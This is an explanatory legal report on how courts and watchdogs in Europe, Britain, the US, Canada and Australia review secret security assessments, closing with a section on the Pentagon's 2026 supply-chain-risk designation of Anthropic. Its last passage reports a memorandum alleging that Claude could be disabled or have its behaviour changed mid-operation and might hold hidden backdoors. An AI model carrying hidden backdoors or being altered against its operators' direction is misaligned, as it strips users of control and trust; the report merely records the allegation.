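Some states have a watchdog that checks secret files on a person's behalf. Belgium's national security authority refused a man a clearance he needed for work because he had taken part in demonstrations. The Supervisory Body for Police Information then checked whether the processing of his data was lawful, and told him only that it had carried out the necessary checks. Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules* reports that the Court of Justice held in *Ligue des droits humains* (2023) that telling someone the result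 of such a check is a legally binding decision, so that person can challenge it in court. The watchdog may sometimes tell the person only the minimum, but the court must then be able to see its reasons, evidence and conclusions.

### A judge alone with the file

In the simplest method, a judge reads the secret evidence without the affected party or its lawyers seeing it, as American judges did with the Saudi pilots' file and Indian judges did with MediaOne's. The judge depends on what the agency chose to put in the file.

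Bulgaria shows how little such a check may achieve. After *Al-Nashif*, its Supreme Administrative Court began reviewing security expulsions, which the law had excluded from review, according to a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. But in another case that the European Court examined, the National Security Service gave the Sofia City Court a copy of the internal document on which it had based an expulsion. The man denied involvement in the activities it described and asked the court to order more evidence. The court ordered none and ruled against him in July 2007, although the classified document it had read was the accusation he disputed.

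*Effective Remedies in National Security-Related Asylum Cases* (2022), a legal note by the refugee-rights organisations ECRE and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, describes similar weaknesses elsewhere. Polish judges received only a summary of the security agencies' evidence, and Cypriot judges did not examine the reasons for the alleged threat. The note contrasts this with *Muhammad and Muhammad*, where the Strasbourg court also expected the reviewing body to show in its written reasons how closely it had looked at the evidence. The excluded party has no other way to learn whether the judge did more than read the file.

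Australia's highest court has allowed judges to review secret evidence that the affected person cannot see. In *SDCV v Director-General of Security* (2022), a foreign national had lost his visa after an adverse ASIO assessment. The tribunal that reviewed the assessment relied partly on evidence that a minister had certified as secret. On appeal, a statute let the Federal Court's judges read that evidence but forbade them to show it to him or his lawyers. The High Court upheld the statute by four votes to three. The majority did not think it made the Federal Court's procedure unfair enough to be unconstitutional. The dissenters thought that a court could not fairly decide against someone who had no means of learning the substance of the evidence.

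The dissenters had the better argument on accuracy because, as in *Regner*, a judge who hears only the agency's account will usually not know, for example, that the affected person was in hospital on the day of an alleged meeting. The majority's position still helps that person in practice, because a judge who has seen the secret evidence can at least overturn a decision that the evidence plainly fails to support.

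### Special advocates and closed hearings

In *Chahal*, the European Court of Human Rights pointed to a Canadian procedure that human rights groups had described to it. A judge heard all the evidence in private, and a security-cleared lawyer appointed by the court cross-examined the witnesses in place of the excluded person. Britain followed this model in 1997, when Parliament created SIAC, the immigration tribunal that later heard ZZ's appeal, and provided for special advocates to fill the lawyer's role.

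Britain's ordinary civil courts had no such procedure. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), former Guantánamo Bay detainees sued the British government over its alleged part in their mistreatment, and the government asked to defend itself with evidence that only the judge and special advocates would see. The UK Supreme Court refused. The judges could not adopt a procedure that departed so far from an open trial unless Parliament authorised it. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A closed material procedure under the Act runs roughly as follows:

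1. The government, or another party, asks the judge to permit closed evidence. The judge may agree if the party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The government divides its evidence into open material, which everyone sees, and closed material, which only the judge and the special advocates see. The special advocates can argue that more of it should be open, and the judge can require a gist.
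3. The judge first hears arguments with everyone present, and then holds a closed session without the affected party and its lawyers.
4. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the affected party cannot read.

The first challenge under Britain's investment-screening law was heard partly in closed session. In January 2021 LetterOne, an investment group, bought the fibre broadband start-up later called Upp. The government ordered it to sell the whole company under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 because sanctioned Russian owners might regain influence over the network. In the High Court case, *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), two special advocates represented the group in the closed session. Travers Smith's *Stringent UK company and data protection laws are no defence* explains that Mrs Justice Farbey reached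 her decision on the open evidence, which let LetterOne read why it lost, and that the closed evidence supported the decision.

An earlier dispute in the same case concerned the gists, or summaries, of closed documents. According to Travers Smith, the government had at first presented various gists so that they looked like complete originals, and another judge considered the practice in February 2024. The danger is that a lawyer who mistakes a summary for the whole document will not ask what is missing.

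Judges may also hold unnecessary closed hearings. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. It insisted that the UK Supreme Court read a closed judgment by the trial judge. The justices held their first closed hearing to do so, and afterwards said that nothing in the closed judgment could have affected their reasoning. A special advocate who has read the material can help by warning the court in advance that it does not need a closed hearing.

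The main weakness of special advocates is still the limits on their communication with the person concerned. ECRE and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee conclude that a representative who cannot communicate with that person after reading the file does not make the hearing adversarial. This standard is stricter than the one in *A and Others*, where special advocates were enough if the detainee could give them useful instructions.

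Canada has made it easier for people to answer secret evidence against them. In 2007, its Supreme Court found the procedure for expelling foreign nationals on security grounds unconstitutional because nobody represented the excluded person in the closed sessions. Parliament then added special advocates to represent people in those sessions. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the new system on conditions. The judge must ensure that the person receives enough information to instruct the lawyers. If disclosing that information would harm national security, the ministers must withdraw the evidence it relates to. After reading the file, special advocates may ask the judge for permission to speak to the person, and the Court told judges to grant it generously. A special advocate could then ask, for example, where the person was in a given month without explaining why the month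 matters. The person may still guess the reason, so the judge has to weigh the risk of each question.

### Leaving the secret evidence out

Germany and France avoid using closed evidence to decide the merits of a case. According to ECRE and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, an authority in either country must give factual reasons for a security decision. It can withhold some information if the reasons it discloses are enough to support the decision, but it must disclose any secret document it refers to. Judges may not base a judgment on facts not disclosed to all the parties. In Germany, a special panel of judges can read a withheld file, but only to decide whether the authority may withhold it, and the judges who then decide the case do so without the file.

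This rule forces an agency to decide before the hearing which evidence it can safely reveal. It also makes the judgment easier to check, since the affected party has seen every fact in it. But a court may have to overturn a correct decision when the state cannot reveal its best evidence. The rule's effect also depends on who has the burden of proof. Leaving out the secret evidence helps a licensed company when the state must prove that the company is dangerous, but it can hurt a person who must prove that a refusal was discriminatory, as Tariq had to, because the missing file may contain the proof.

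Judges elsewhere sometimes choose not to rely on secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld an Act of Congress that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased with that choice.

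A judge has less freedom to do this when an agency keeps the reasons for its decision secret. The D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) concerned the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which also includes Hesai. The Secretary of Defense had listed the drone maker DJI in January 2025 because he found that it knowingly received Chinese government assistance through programmes linked to military planning, and that it contributed to China's defence industry. He gave DJI a report but blacked out everything in the section on the second finding except the heading.

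The trial judge upheld the second finding without reading the classified version of the report, where the Secretary's reasons would have been. The judge relied instead on the government lawyers' arguments and on facts from other parts of the report. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that this broke the *Chenery* principle, a basic rule of American administrative law that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave. The classified reasons might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers emphasised. The government asked the appeal judges to read the classified record themselves, but they sent the case back so that the trial court could do it first. The trial court may also decide how much of the classified record DJI or its lawyers can see.

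The FCC avoided this problem with the Chinese carriers by finding in its order that the unclassified evidence was enough. A regulator that wants the same protection must make that finding when it decides, because its lawyers cannot make it afterwards.

### How closely judges examine the facts

Giving a judge access to the secret file is a weak check if the judge then accepts whatever it contains. European and British courts differ considerably on how far a judge should go in questioning the evidence.

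The European Union's strictest standard comes from a sanctions case. In October 2001, after the United States had designated Yassin Abdullah Kadi a terrorist, a UN Security Council committee added him to its list of people whose funds states had to freeze, and the EU froze his. The Court of Justice ruled for him in 2008, but the European Commission kept him on the EU's own list. The Commission's only evidence was the committee's summary of reasons, so it was relying on another body's conclusion, much as Hungary's asylum office did.

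In the second case, *Kadi II* (2013), the Advocate General advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to limit its review of the substance, but the Court required the measure to have a "sufficiently solid factual basis". Judges must verify the allegations, not just ask whether they would justify the measure if true. The authority must show that its reasons are well founded, so the listed person does not have to disprove them. The authority cannot withhold its evidence from the EU courts on the ground that it is secret, although it need not produce everything it has.

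The Court also held that, if the listed person disputes the summary, the Commission must examine the objections carefully and impartially before the case reaches a judge. It must consider whether to ask the UN committee, and through it the state that proposed the listing, for the underlying evidence. The duty of inquiry therefore applies even when a regulator is carrying out an international obligation.

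Kadi won. According to *Commission v. Kadi*, a journal note on the judgment, most of the allegations were detailed enough for him to answer, but the EU authorities produced no evidence to support them once he did. One allegation failed because it was too vague. According to ECRE and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the allegation was that he had owned firms in Albania that channelled money to extremists, but it did not identify the firms, the extremists or when this happened.

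British courts leave the assessment of security risk largely to the executive. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords let the Home Secretary treat a Pakistani cleric as a security risk although the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) thought the allegations unproven. According to the case-law website Casemine, the ruling means that the executive evaluates the risk and need not prove the underlying facts on the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court built on *Rehman* in *Begum* (2021), which concerned a woman who lost her British citizenship after leaving London as a schoolgirl to join the Islamic State group (ISIL) in Syria. The court held that SIAC should review the Home Secretary's security assessment on public law principles, such as rationality, and should not substitute its own assessment.

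The UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) explains the reasoning most fully. The Home Secretary had taken British citizenship from a woman known as U3, who had lived in ISIL territory with her husband and children, and later refused to let her return to the children in Britain. The Security Service had advised that she was aligned with ISIL and would be a risk. The court unanimously rejected U3's argument that SIAC should make its own findings on the "building blocks" of this assessment, including whether she had aligned with ISIL, and send the case back if those findings could lead to a different view of the threat.

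One of their reasons was that a risk is a possibility, so evidence that falls short of proof can still establish one. Security assessments often combine several inconclusive items that together give reasonable grounds for concern. The other reason was that Parliament had made the Home Secretary responsible for the judgment. The Home Secretary has expert advisers and answers to Parliament, and a court will always give weight to that. SIAC should therefore ask whether the evidence as a whole provides a rational basis for the decision.

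Suppose the only evidence against the telecoms firm is the informant's report, and the judge thinks it is 40% likely to be true. A British court could still uphold the restriction under *U3*, because a 40% chance that an engineer is passing network plans to a foreign military may be a serious risk. Under *Kadi II*, the authority would have to substantiate its allegation, and a judge who thinks the allegation is more likely false than true may well disregard it. The EU result is uncertain, because the Court of Justice did not specify how likely an allegation must be and the authority might describe its ground as a risk rather than a past act.

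The British approach to risk makes sense, because an aviation regulator should not ignore a 40% chance of a bomb. But inconclusive items add up to stronger evidence only if they are independent. Three reports that all come from one dismissed employee are no stronger than a single report, and the agency's summary may not reveal that they share a source. The argument from accountability to Parliament is also weaker for secret assessments than for other decisions, since most members will never see the evidence either.

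Under *U3*, SIAC can still make findings of fact, admit evidence that postdates the decision, and consider an assessment the government has updated in response to the appeal. The justices held that this meets Convention standards, in language close to that of *Al-Nashif*. SIAC is independent, can see the evidence, and can intervene if an assessment has no reasonable basis in the facts.

Courts have applied the constitutional part of the reasoning beyond citizenship cases. Within two months, High Court judges had cited the UK Supreme Court in several other disputes on how much weight to give ministers' security judgments, including a challenge by the human rights group Al-Haq to arms exports to Israel. In *LetterOne*, the High Court used *Begum* to reject the argument that the minister should have considered milder powers under telecoms law. Mrs Justice Farbey called his choice between statutes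 "non-justiciable or on the cusp of being so", meaning that a court can hardly rule on it.

LetterOne accepted that its purchase created a security risk and argued only that the government could have controlled the risk without a forced sale. Officials had presented the minister with a package of controls that included government approval of board appointments, limits on the group's access to information and an independent auditor. They had also told him about the group's objections to a sale. Covington's *Five takeaways from the first court challenge* (2025) says the judgment leaves the government a wide margin of discretion, and Clifford Chance's *UK High Court Upholds Government Order to Divest* (2024) calls the ruling a reminder of the courts' deference on security.

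Even in that case, the judge decided for herself whether the procedure had been fair. She found that it had, because the group had received the gist of the risks and had made written representations three times. She gave the minister much more room to decide what inquiries to make. This division is sensible, since judges know more about fair procedure than ministers do. But the Security Service has no obvious advantage in judging whether an auditor and a restricted board would have contained the risk, which is a practical question about company governance.

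*Bank Mellat* shows that a British court can reject a security measure as a poor fit for the threat without disputing the intelligence or needing secret sources. A majority of the justices accepted that Iran's nuclear programme was a serious threat. They quashed the Treasury's order because it singled out one bank for a problem that other Iranian banks also posed, and because the Treasury had not let the bank respond first.

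The European Court of Human Rights also defers to states less uniformly than it once did. According to a research report for the Council of Europe, states no longer always have broad latitude on national security, and they have none in cases like *Chahal*, which concerned ill-treatment abroad.

American judges apply the same lenient "substantial evidence" test that the Saudi pilots faced. The D.C. Circuit upheld the open finding against DJI based on a news article, which reported that China had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that such centres receive subsidies and tax benefits. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any assistance through this status, but the judges gave their assertion no weight. DJI had little opportunity to put evidence on the point into the record beforehand, because the Secretary listed it without advance notice.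 The lenient test is harder to justify in such cases, where only one side has supplied the record.

### What happens when a decision fails the check

A court that finds a security decision unlawful may annul it, send it back to the authority, or make the state choose between disclosing the evidence and giving up part of its case.

Under *Kadi II*, the EU courts examine each ground separately and disregard any that the authority cannot support. If no sufficient ground remains, they annul the measure. But one detailed and substantiated ground can be enough to uphold the measure even if all the others fail, which gives an authority a reason to list as many as it can. Annulment does not prevent the authority from acting again on better evidence.

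English judges can quash an unlawful decision, but under the Senior Courts Act 1981 they must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The government relied on this rule as a fallback argument in *LetterOne*. It conceded that officials had misdescribed the purpose of a telecoms security law when they rejected one of LetterOne's proposals. Mrs Justice Farbey said she could not possibly grant relief for minor errors of that kind.

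The second case under the investment-screening law ended similarly. In November 2024 the government ordered a holding company to sell its interest in Future Technology Devices International, a Scottish chip designer (High Court, 2025). The judges accepted that the government had made a procedural error but did not consider it serious enough to invalidate the order, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime*. The rule that lets such orders stand saves the government from repeating a decision that would come out the same way, but it is less suited to secret evidence, because the judge has to predict the outcome from a file that the affected party has never answered. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit refused to make that prediction.

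American courts often send a decision back, which can leave the company's position unchanged. The D.C. Circuit, for example, did not remove DJI from the list. The trial court will have to examine the secret reasons and may find them adequate. The Secretary had also listed DJI again in June 2026, before the ruling, partly for new reasons. The judges did not decide whether the reasons for that second listing were sound.

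If a judge in a British closed material procedure finds no good reason to withhold a document and the government still refuses to disclose it, the judge can stop the government from relying on that material or order it to concede the point. The Canadian government faces much the same choice under *Harkat*. These rules give the state a reason to disclose before the judge decides the case, whereas annulment comes only at the end.

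The European Court of Human Rights can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot quash a national decision. Al-Nashif won in 2002, three years after Bulgaria had deported him. The Court does not always award money when it finds a violation. In *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), Bulgaria's State Agency for National Security had refused to say whether it held intelligence on the applicants. The Court found that the law gave them too little protection against arbitrary handling of such data, and considered that finding sufficient compensation for any non-financial harm.

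Delay can weaken any of these remedies. In January 2025 the High Court refused to suspend the sale order against the owner of Future Technology Devices International while its case was pending, though it ordered an expedited hearing. Chahal spent more than six years in detention before the Strasbourg judgment. A company that has to sell a business or replace a network during the litigation may be unable to get it back even if it wins. The decision whether to suspend an order can therefore matter as much as the final judgment, and judges often have to make it before they have read the secret evidence closely.

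## What was found when secret assessments were checked

How far a court or regulator should trust a secret assessment depends partly on how often such assessments are wrong. Outsiders can rarely find this out, but some judges, watchdogs and engineers in the United States, Australia and Britain have had access to secret files or products, and some of their findings are public. They checked very different things, from ticked boxes on a form to the software in mobile base stations, so their counts cannot be combined into one error rate.

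### A no-fly listing made by mistake

In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, and held her for about two hours because she was on the no-fly list. An FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, had put her there two months earlier by filling in a form incorrectly. The form listed six terrorist-screening databases and told agents to tick the ones a person should *not* go into. Kelley mistakenly ticked the four he wanted her in and left the no-fly list and a border-inspection database blank, which put her on both, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019).

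Officials removed Ibrahim from the no-fly list at about the time of her arrest, and she flew the next day. But a State Department official already had a stack of visas, including hers, to revoke because of FBI watchlist entries. The official wrote that these entries contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn why the FBI was investigating someone, the official would have had to contact each agent, and agents were slow to call back. The official's office therefore treated the opening of an investigation as a sufficient sign that a person might be ineligible, and it revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. It had even less information than Hungary's asylum office in *GM*, which at least had another body's conclusion that the refugee was dangerous.

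Ibrahim, by then in Malaysia, asked for a review in March 2005. Almost a year later, after she had sued, the Transportation Security Administration replied that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, but did not say whether hers were among them. In February 2006 an official asked for her removal from all watchlists because the case had closed and she had no link to terrorism. The government then took her off the central database, put her back and took her off again. But in 2009 it relisted her under a secret exception to its reasonable suspicion standard.

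Meanwhile the government argued that she had no standing to sue from abroad, and it repeated the argument after the appeals court had rejected it. It also claimed secrecy, and in April 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder declared under penalty of perjury that disclosing the information she wanted could significantly harm national security, according to The Intercept (2014). The Intercept presents this as an attempt to hide a wrongly ticked box, which is only partly fair because the trial judge upheld the secrecy claim for nearly all the classified documents. But he also found that revealing Kelley's mistake exposed no worthwhile source or method.

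In May 2013 the government admitted in a written answer that it had listed Ibrahim inadvertently. In September her lawyers questioned Kelley under oath, over the government's objections, and he learned only then that he had misread the form almost nine years earlier. Shortly before the December trial the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that state secrets lay at its core, although it had earlier assured him that neither side would rely on withheld material. Judge William Alsup refused in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014). He compared a mistaken entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away" and ordered the agencies to trace and correct the error in every database.

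A cleared official or judge who read only Kelley's form would have seen a valid nomination. Catching the error required asking Kelley what he had meant, and that took a law firm willing to work for years without pay. The same misreading could also have kept a dangerous person off the no-fly list, if an agent had ticked that box intending to add them, and no lawsuit would have exposed the mistake.

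Ibrahim's case is a poor guide to cases in which the facts are disputed. An expert witness for Ibrahim noted in Just Security that the error was blatant and the government had conceded she was no threat, which left harder cases undecided. The judge also found that her later visa refusals were based on separate classified information, which he held he could not review.

He did cite figures on the watchlist as a whole, from an audit that the Justice Department published in September 2007. Of 105 records the auditors examined, 38% contained errors or inconsistencies that the screening centre's own quality checks had missed. When the centre reviewed the no-fly list in 2006 and 2007, it decided to cut the list from 71,872 records to 34,230. It also closed 388 complaints from travellers between January 2005 and February 2007, and about a fifth of them led to the removal of a name. These figures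 cover faulty or unnecessary records and don't show how many innocent people were listed, since a record with the wrong date of birth may still describe a real suspect.

### Errors in applications to a secret court

When the FBI wants to wiretap or search someone for foreign intelligence, it usually needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and hears only from the government. The judge therefore depends on the FBI's account much as a regulator depends on a security agency's. In 2001, after the court complained of errors in 75 applications, the FBI adopted a safeguard called the Woods Procedures. They require the agent to compile a file with a document supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor to sign a form confirming it.

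In 2019 the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reported significant errors or omissions in all four surveillance applications it had examined from the investigation into links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. The department later accepted that at least two of them had lacked probable cause. The inspectors then checked ordinary applications to see whether the problem was wider. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports the results, some of which the inspectors had published in a March 2020 memorandum.

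The inspectors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications about American citizens or residents that those offices had submitted between October 2014 and September 2019. They picked the cases by hand to include both terrorism and espionage investigations. They compared each factual statement with the Woods file, but did not search the rest of the case records, look for facts the agents had left out, or judge whether an error mattered.

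The FBI could not find the original files for four of the 29 applications, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. FBI and department lawyers then rechecked all 29 applications against all the FBI's records and reported 209 errors in 27 of them to the court.

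| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material, meaning that it could influence the judge's decision | 4 | The application said the target had expressed support for an organisation, but not that the remarks were meant to provoke law enforcement |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The target had returned from a different continent, not from the country of concern |
| Wrong date | 42 | Officials had reviewed some records in July 2015, not November |
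| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" for "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document anywhere | 17 | The application said a relative of the target had told an informant something, but the file did not show where the informant had learned it |
| Wrong source named | 15 | Information credited to social media had come from an informant |

The Woods file lacked adequate support for another 209 statements, although the FBI later found that support elsewhere. The department concluded that none of the errors undermined probable cause.

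A commentary on the legal site Lawfare called the mistakes mostly technical, since none had affected a ruling on an application. The FBI defended itself by counting errors per factual statement instead of per application. In the first 14 applications, its lawyers had flagged 64 of roughly 2,651 statements, or 2.4%, and judged only one error material. By comparison, 93% of the 29 applications contained at least one reported error. Neither percentage measures how often the FBI asked to watch the wrong person, which according to the department never happened in this sample.

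However, the department was judging applications that it had approved and filed. FBI field staff had at first denied 30 errors that the department's lawyers later reported to the court. One of the 30 was among the four material errors, and the field office had called it "subjective". Earlier internal reviews had recorded about 390 problems and classed none as material. The FBI had described 201 errors as non-material in a press statement, but the inspectors noted that 124 of them were more than typing or date mistakes.

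The FBI also checked whether it still had all its Woods files. For more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, at least 183 files (about 2.6%) were missing or incomplete. The department told the court that the FBI had "accounted for" every file, but that included files its offices had just rebuilt.

The inspectors blamed weak supervision above all. In most files, the only evidence of a supervisor's review was a signature, and the supervisors who signed had missed more than 400 faults. Agents and supervisors who know a case well may also assume a statement has support without checking. The inspectors therefore recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file. This matters to a regulator who is told that an agency has checked its assessment, because the FBI's assurances of this kind were often wrong about the paperwork, even if the conclusions held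 up.

A perfect Woods file can prove that an application repeats an informant's report correctly, but not that the informant told the truth.

### A reviewer for refugees in Australia

In 2012 the Australian government created the Independent Reviewer of Adverse Security Assessments for refugees held in immigration detention after an adverse ASIO assessment. It did so because the ASIO Act gives most people without permanent visas no right to have a tribunal review an assessment made for a visa decision. The Reviewer reads the material ASIO relied on, gives an opinion on whether the assessment was an appropriate outcome, and then reviews each case every year. Philip Moss held the post from January 2022 to January 2025.

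According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department, ASIO's Director-General must respond to each opinion but does not have to accept it. The attorney-general, the home affairs minister and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security receive copies. Similarly, the advice of the British panel in *Chahal* did not bind the Home Secretary, but under the Australian scheme the applicant learns the outcome and ASIO must publish statistics.

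The Australian Attorney-General's Department requires the Reviewer to count separately how often an assessment was inappropriate given ASIO's own material, how often ASIO acted on a recommendation, and how often a reassessment reached a different result. ASIO publishes the Reviewer's report as an appendix to its annual reports, such as *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024).

The separate counts matter because an assessment can change without having been wrong. Suppose ASIO judges a refugee dangerous because of ties to an armed group, and the group disbands three years later. A new assessment may rightly clear the refugee even if the old one was right, but a count of reversals alone would treat the change as an ASIO error. A finding by the Reviewer that the original material never supported the conclusion is evidence of a mistake. Neither count can reveal a false report within that material unless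 something else in the file contradicts it.

Other Australian figures are less informative. A list published by the Parliament of Australia records ASIO's involvement in tribunal reviews of 12 adverse and two qualified assessments in 2020–21, and in three judicial reviews. It doesn't give the results, so it doesn't show how many of the challenges were justified.

### Testing Huawei's equipment in Britain

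Britain gave outsiders an unusually close view of a technical security assessment without publishing the material behind it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to examine the products it sold to British telecoms operators. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearance. The government's cyber-security specialists, now the National Cyber Security Centre, oversaw the technical work.

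In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded with an oversight board, which first met in 2014. A senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

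The auditors reported no major concerns about independence, and the results support their conclusion. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment in the long term. In 2019 it said Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's faults, and that the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which makes it very hard to be sure that a known flaw has been fixed everywhere.

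The engineers also had trouble confirming that the source code they inspected was the code running in British networks. If the two differ, the engineers inspected the wrong product, however good their inspection was. This problem also affects tests of AI models.

The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Operators received the details they needed, the public learned how serious the problems were, and Huawei could answer specific criticisms. But the tests could not establish whether Beijing would force Huawei to misuse its access, which was the concern behind the Swedish and Estonian decisions. In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American export controls threatened the company's supply of chips and made its future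 products harder to assess.

### How to read the numbers

Each check missed certain mistakes because of how its cases arose or what its reviewers could see.

| Check | How the cases arose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim's trial | She sued | Errors about people who never learn of a listing or cannot afford a long lawsuit |
| Complaints about the watchlist | Travellers complained | People with a wrong listing who did not complain |
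| Surveillance applications | Inspectors chose 29 by hand | Facts the agents left out, and informants who lied |
| Australian Reviewer | Refugees in detention qualified for review | False reports in ASIO's material, and dangerous people whom ASIO had cleared |
| Huawei centre | British operators used the products | Undetected differences between the code tested and the code in use |

The inspectors warned that nobody could project their findings from 29 applications onto the rest. Complaints can be even more misleading, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to complain. Suppose a watchlist has 1,000 people, of whom 50 should not be on it. If half of those 50 complain, and a tenth of the other 950, the agency receives 120 complaints, of which 25 are justified. So 21% of complaints are justified, close to the share that led to a removal in the 2007 audit, although only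 5% of the list is wrong. Complaints can also understate the error rate. If most of the 50 never try to fly, they never discover the listing, and the agency may hear almost entirely from people it listed correctly.

Assessments that prove sound seldom become public. An agency that correctly identified a spy may be unable to say so without exposing its source, while an error like the one in Ibrahim's case leads to a trial and a judgment. Most of these checks also examined people whom an agency had singled out, so the checks reveal almost nothing about people the agencies wrongly cleared. They therefore cannot show whether the agencies are too cautious or not cautious enough overall.

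A better estimate would come from a random sample of assessments, including clearances. The reviewers would need the whole case record and, where possible, the affected party's response to a summary of the case. The Justice Department has taken a few steps in this direction. In 2020 its lawyers began checking a sample of surveillance applications for important facts that agents had left out, and they planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would examine.

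## Two courts on one AI security assessment: Anthropic and the Department of War

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a security assessment of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The Department stopped defending the assessment's main technical claim within about three weeks, whereas the FBI agent's mistake about Rahinah Ibrahim took almost nine years to come to light. The Department acted on the assessment before showing it to Anthropic but later filed the whole record on a public court docket, so the case concerns an untested assessment more than a classified one. Two federal courts have reviewed the Department's decisions and reached opposite results.

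### From contract dispute to security risk

The Department's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

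In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Department held that a supplier should have no say over how the military fights within the law.

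On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate the company. He said that no military contractor could do any business with it and that the decision was final. He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

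### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. He must first consult procurement officials, then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Department's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The statute itself does not require the Secretary to hear the company first. The California judge thought this was presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign adversaries without constitutional rights.

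The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the law allows what the D.C. Circuit called "truncated statutory procedures" when there is an urgent national security interest. Hegseth used these procedures. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March that took effect at once, and the written determination on 19 March. Anthropic asked the Department to reconsider and received an answer by early June.

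| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | A person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating the product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
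| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld, two to one (25 September 2026) |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days from the notice to file a challenge (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

### The four-page memorandum

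The risk analysis behind the section 3252 designation was a memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Its author was Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift", or degrade, as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He argued that the contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

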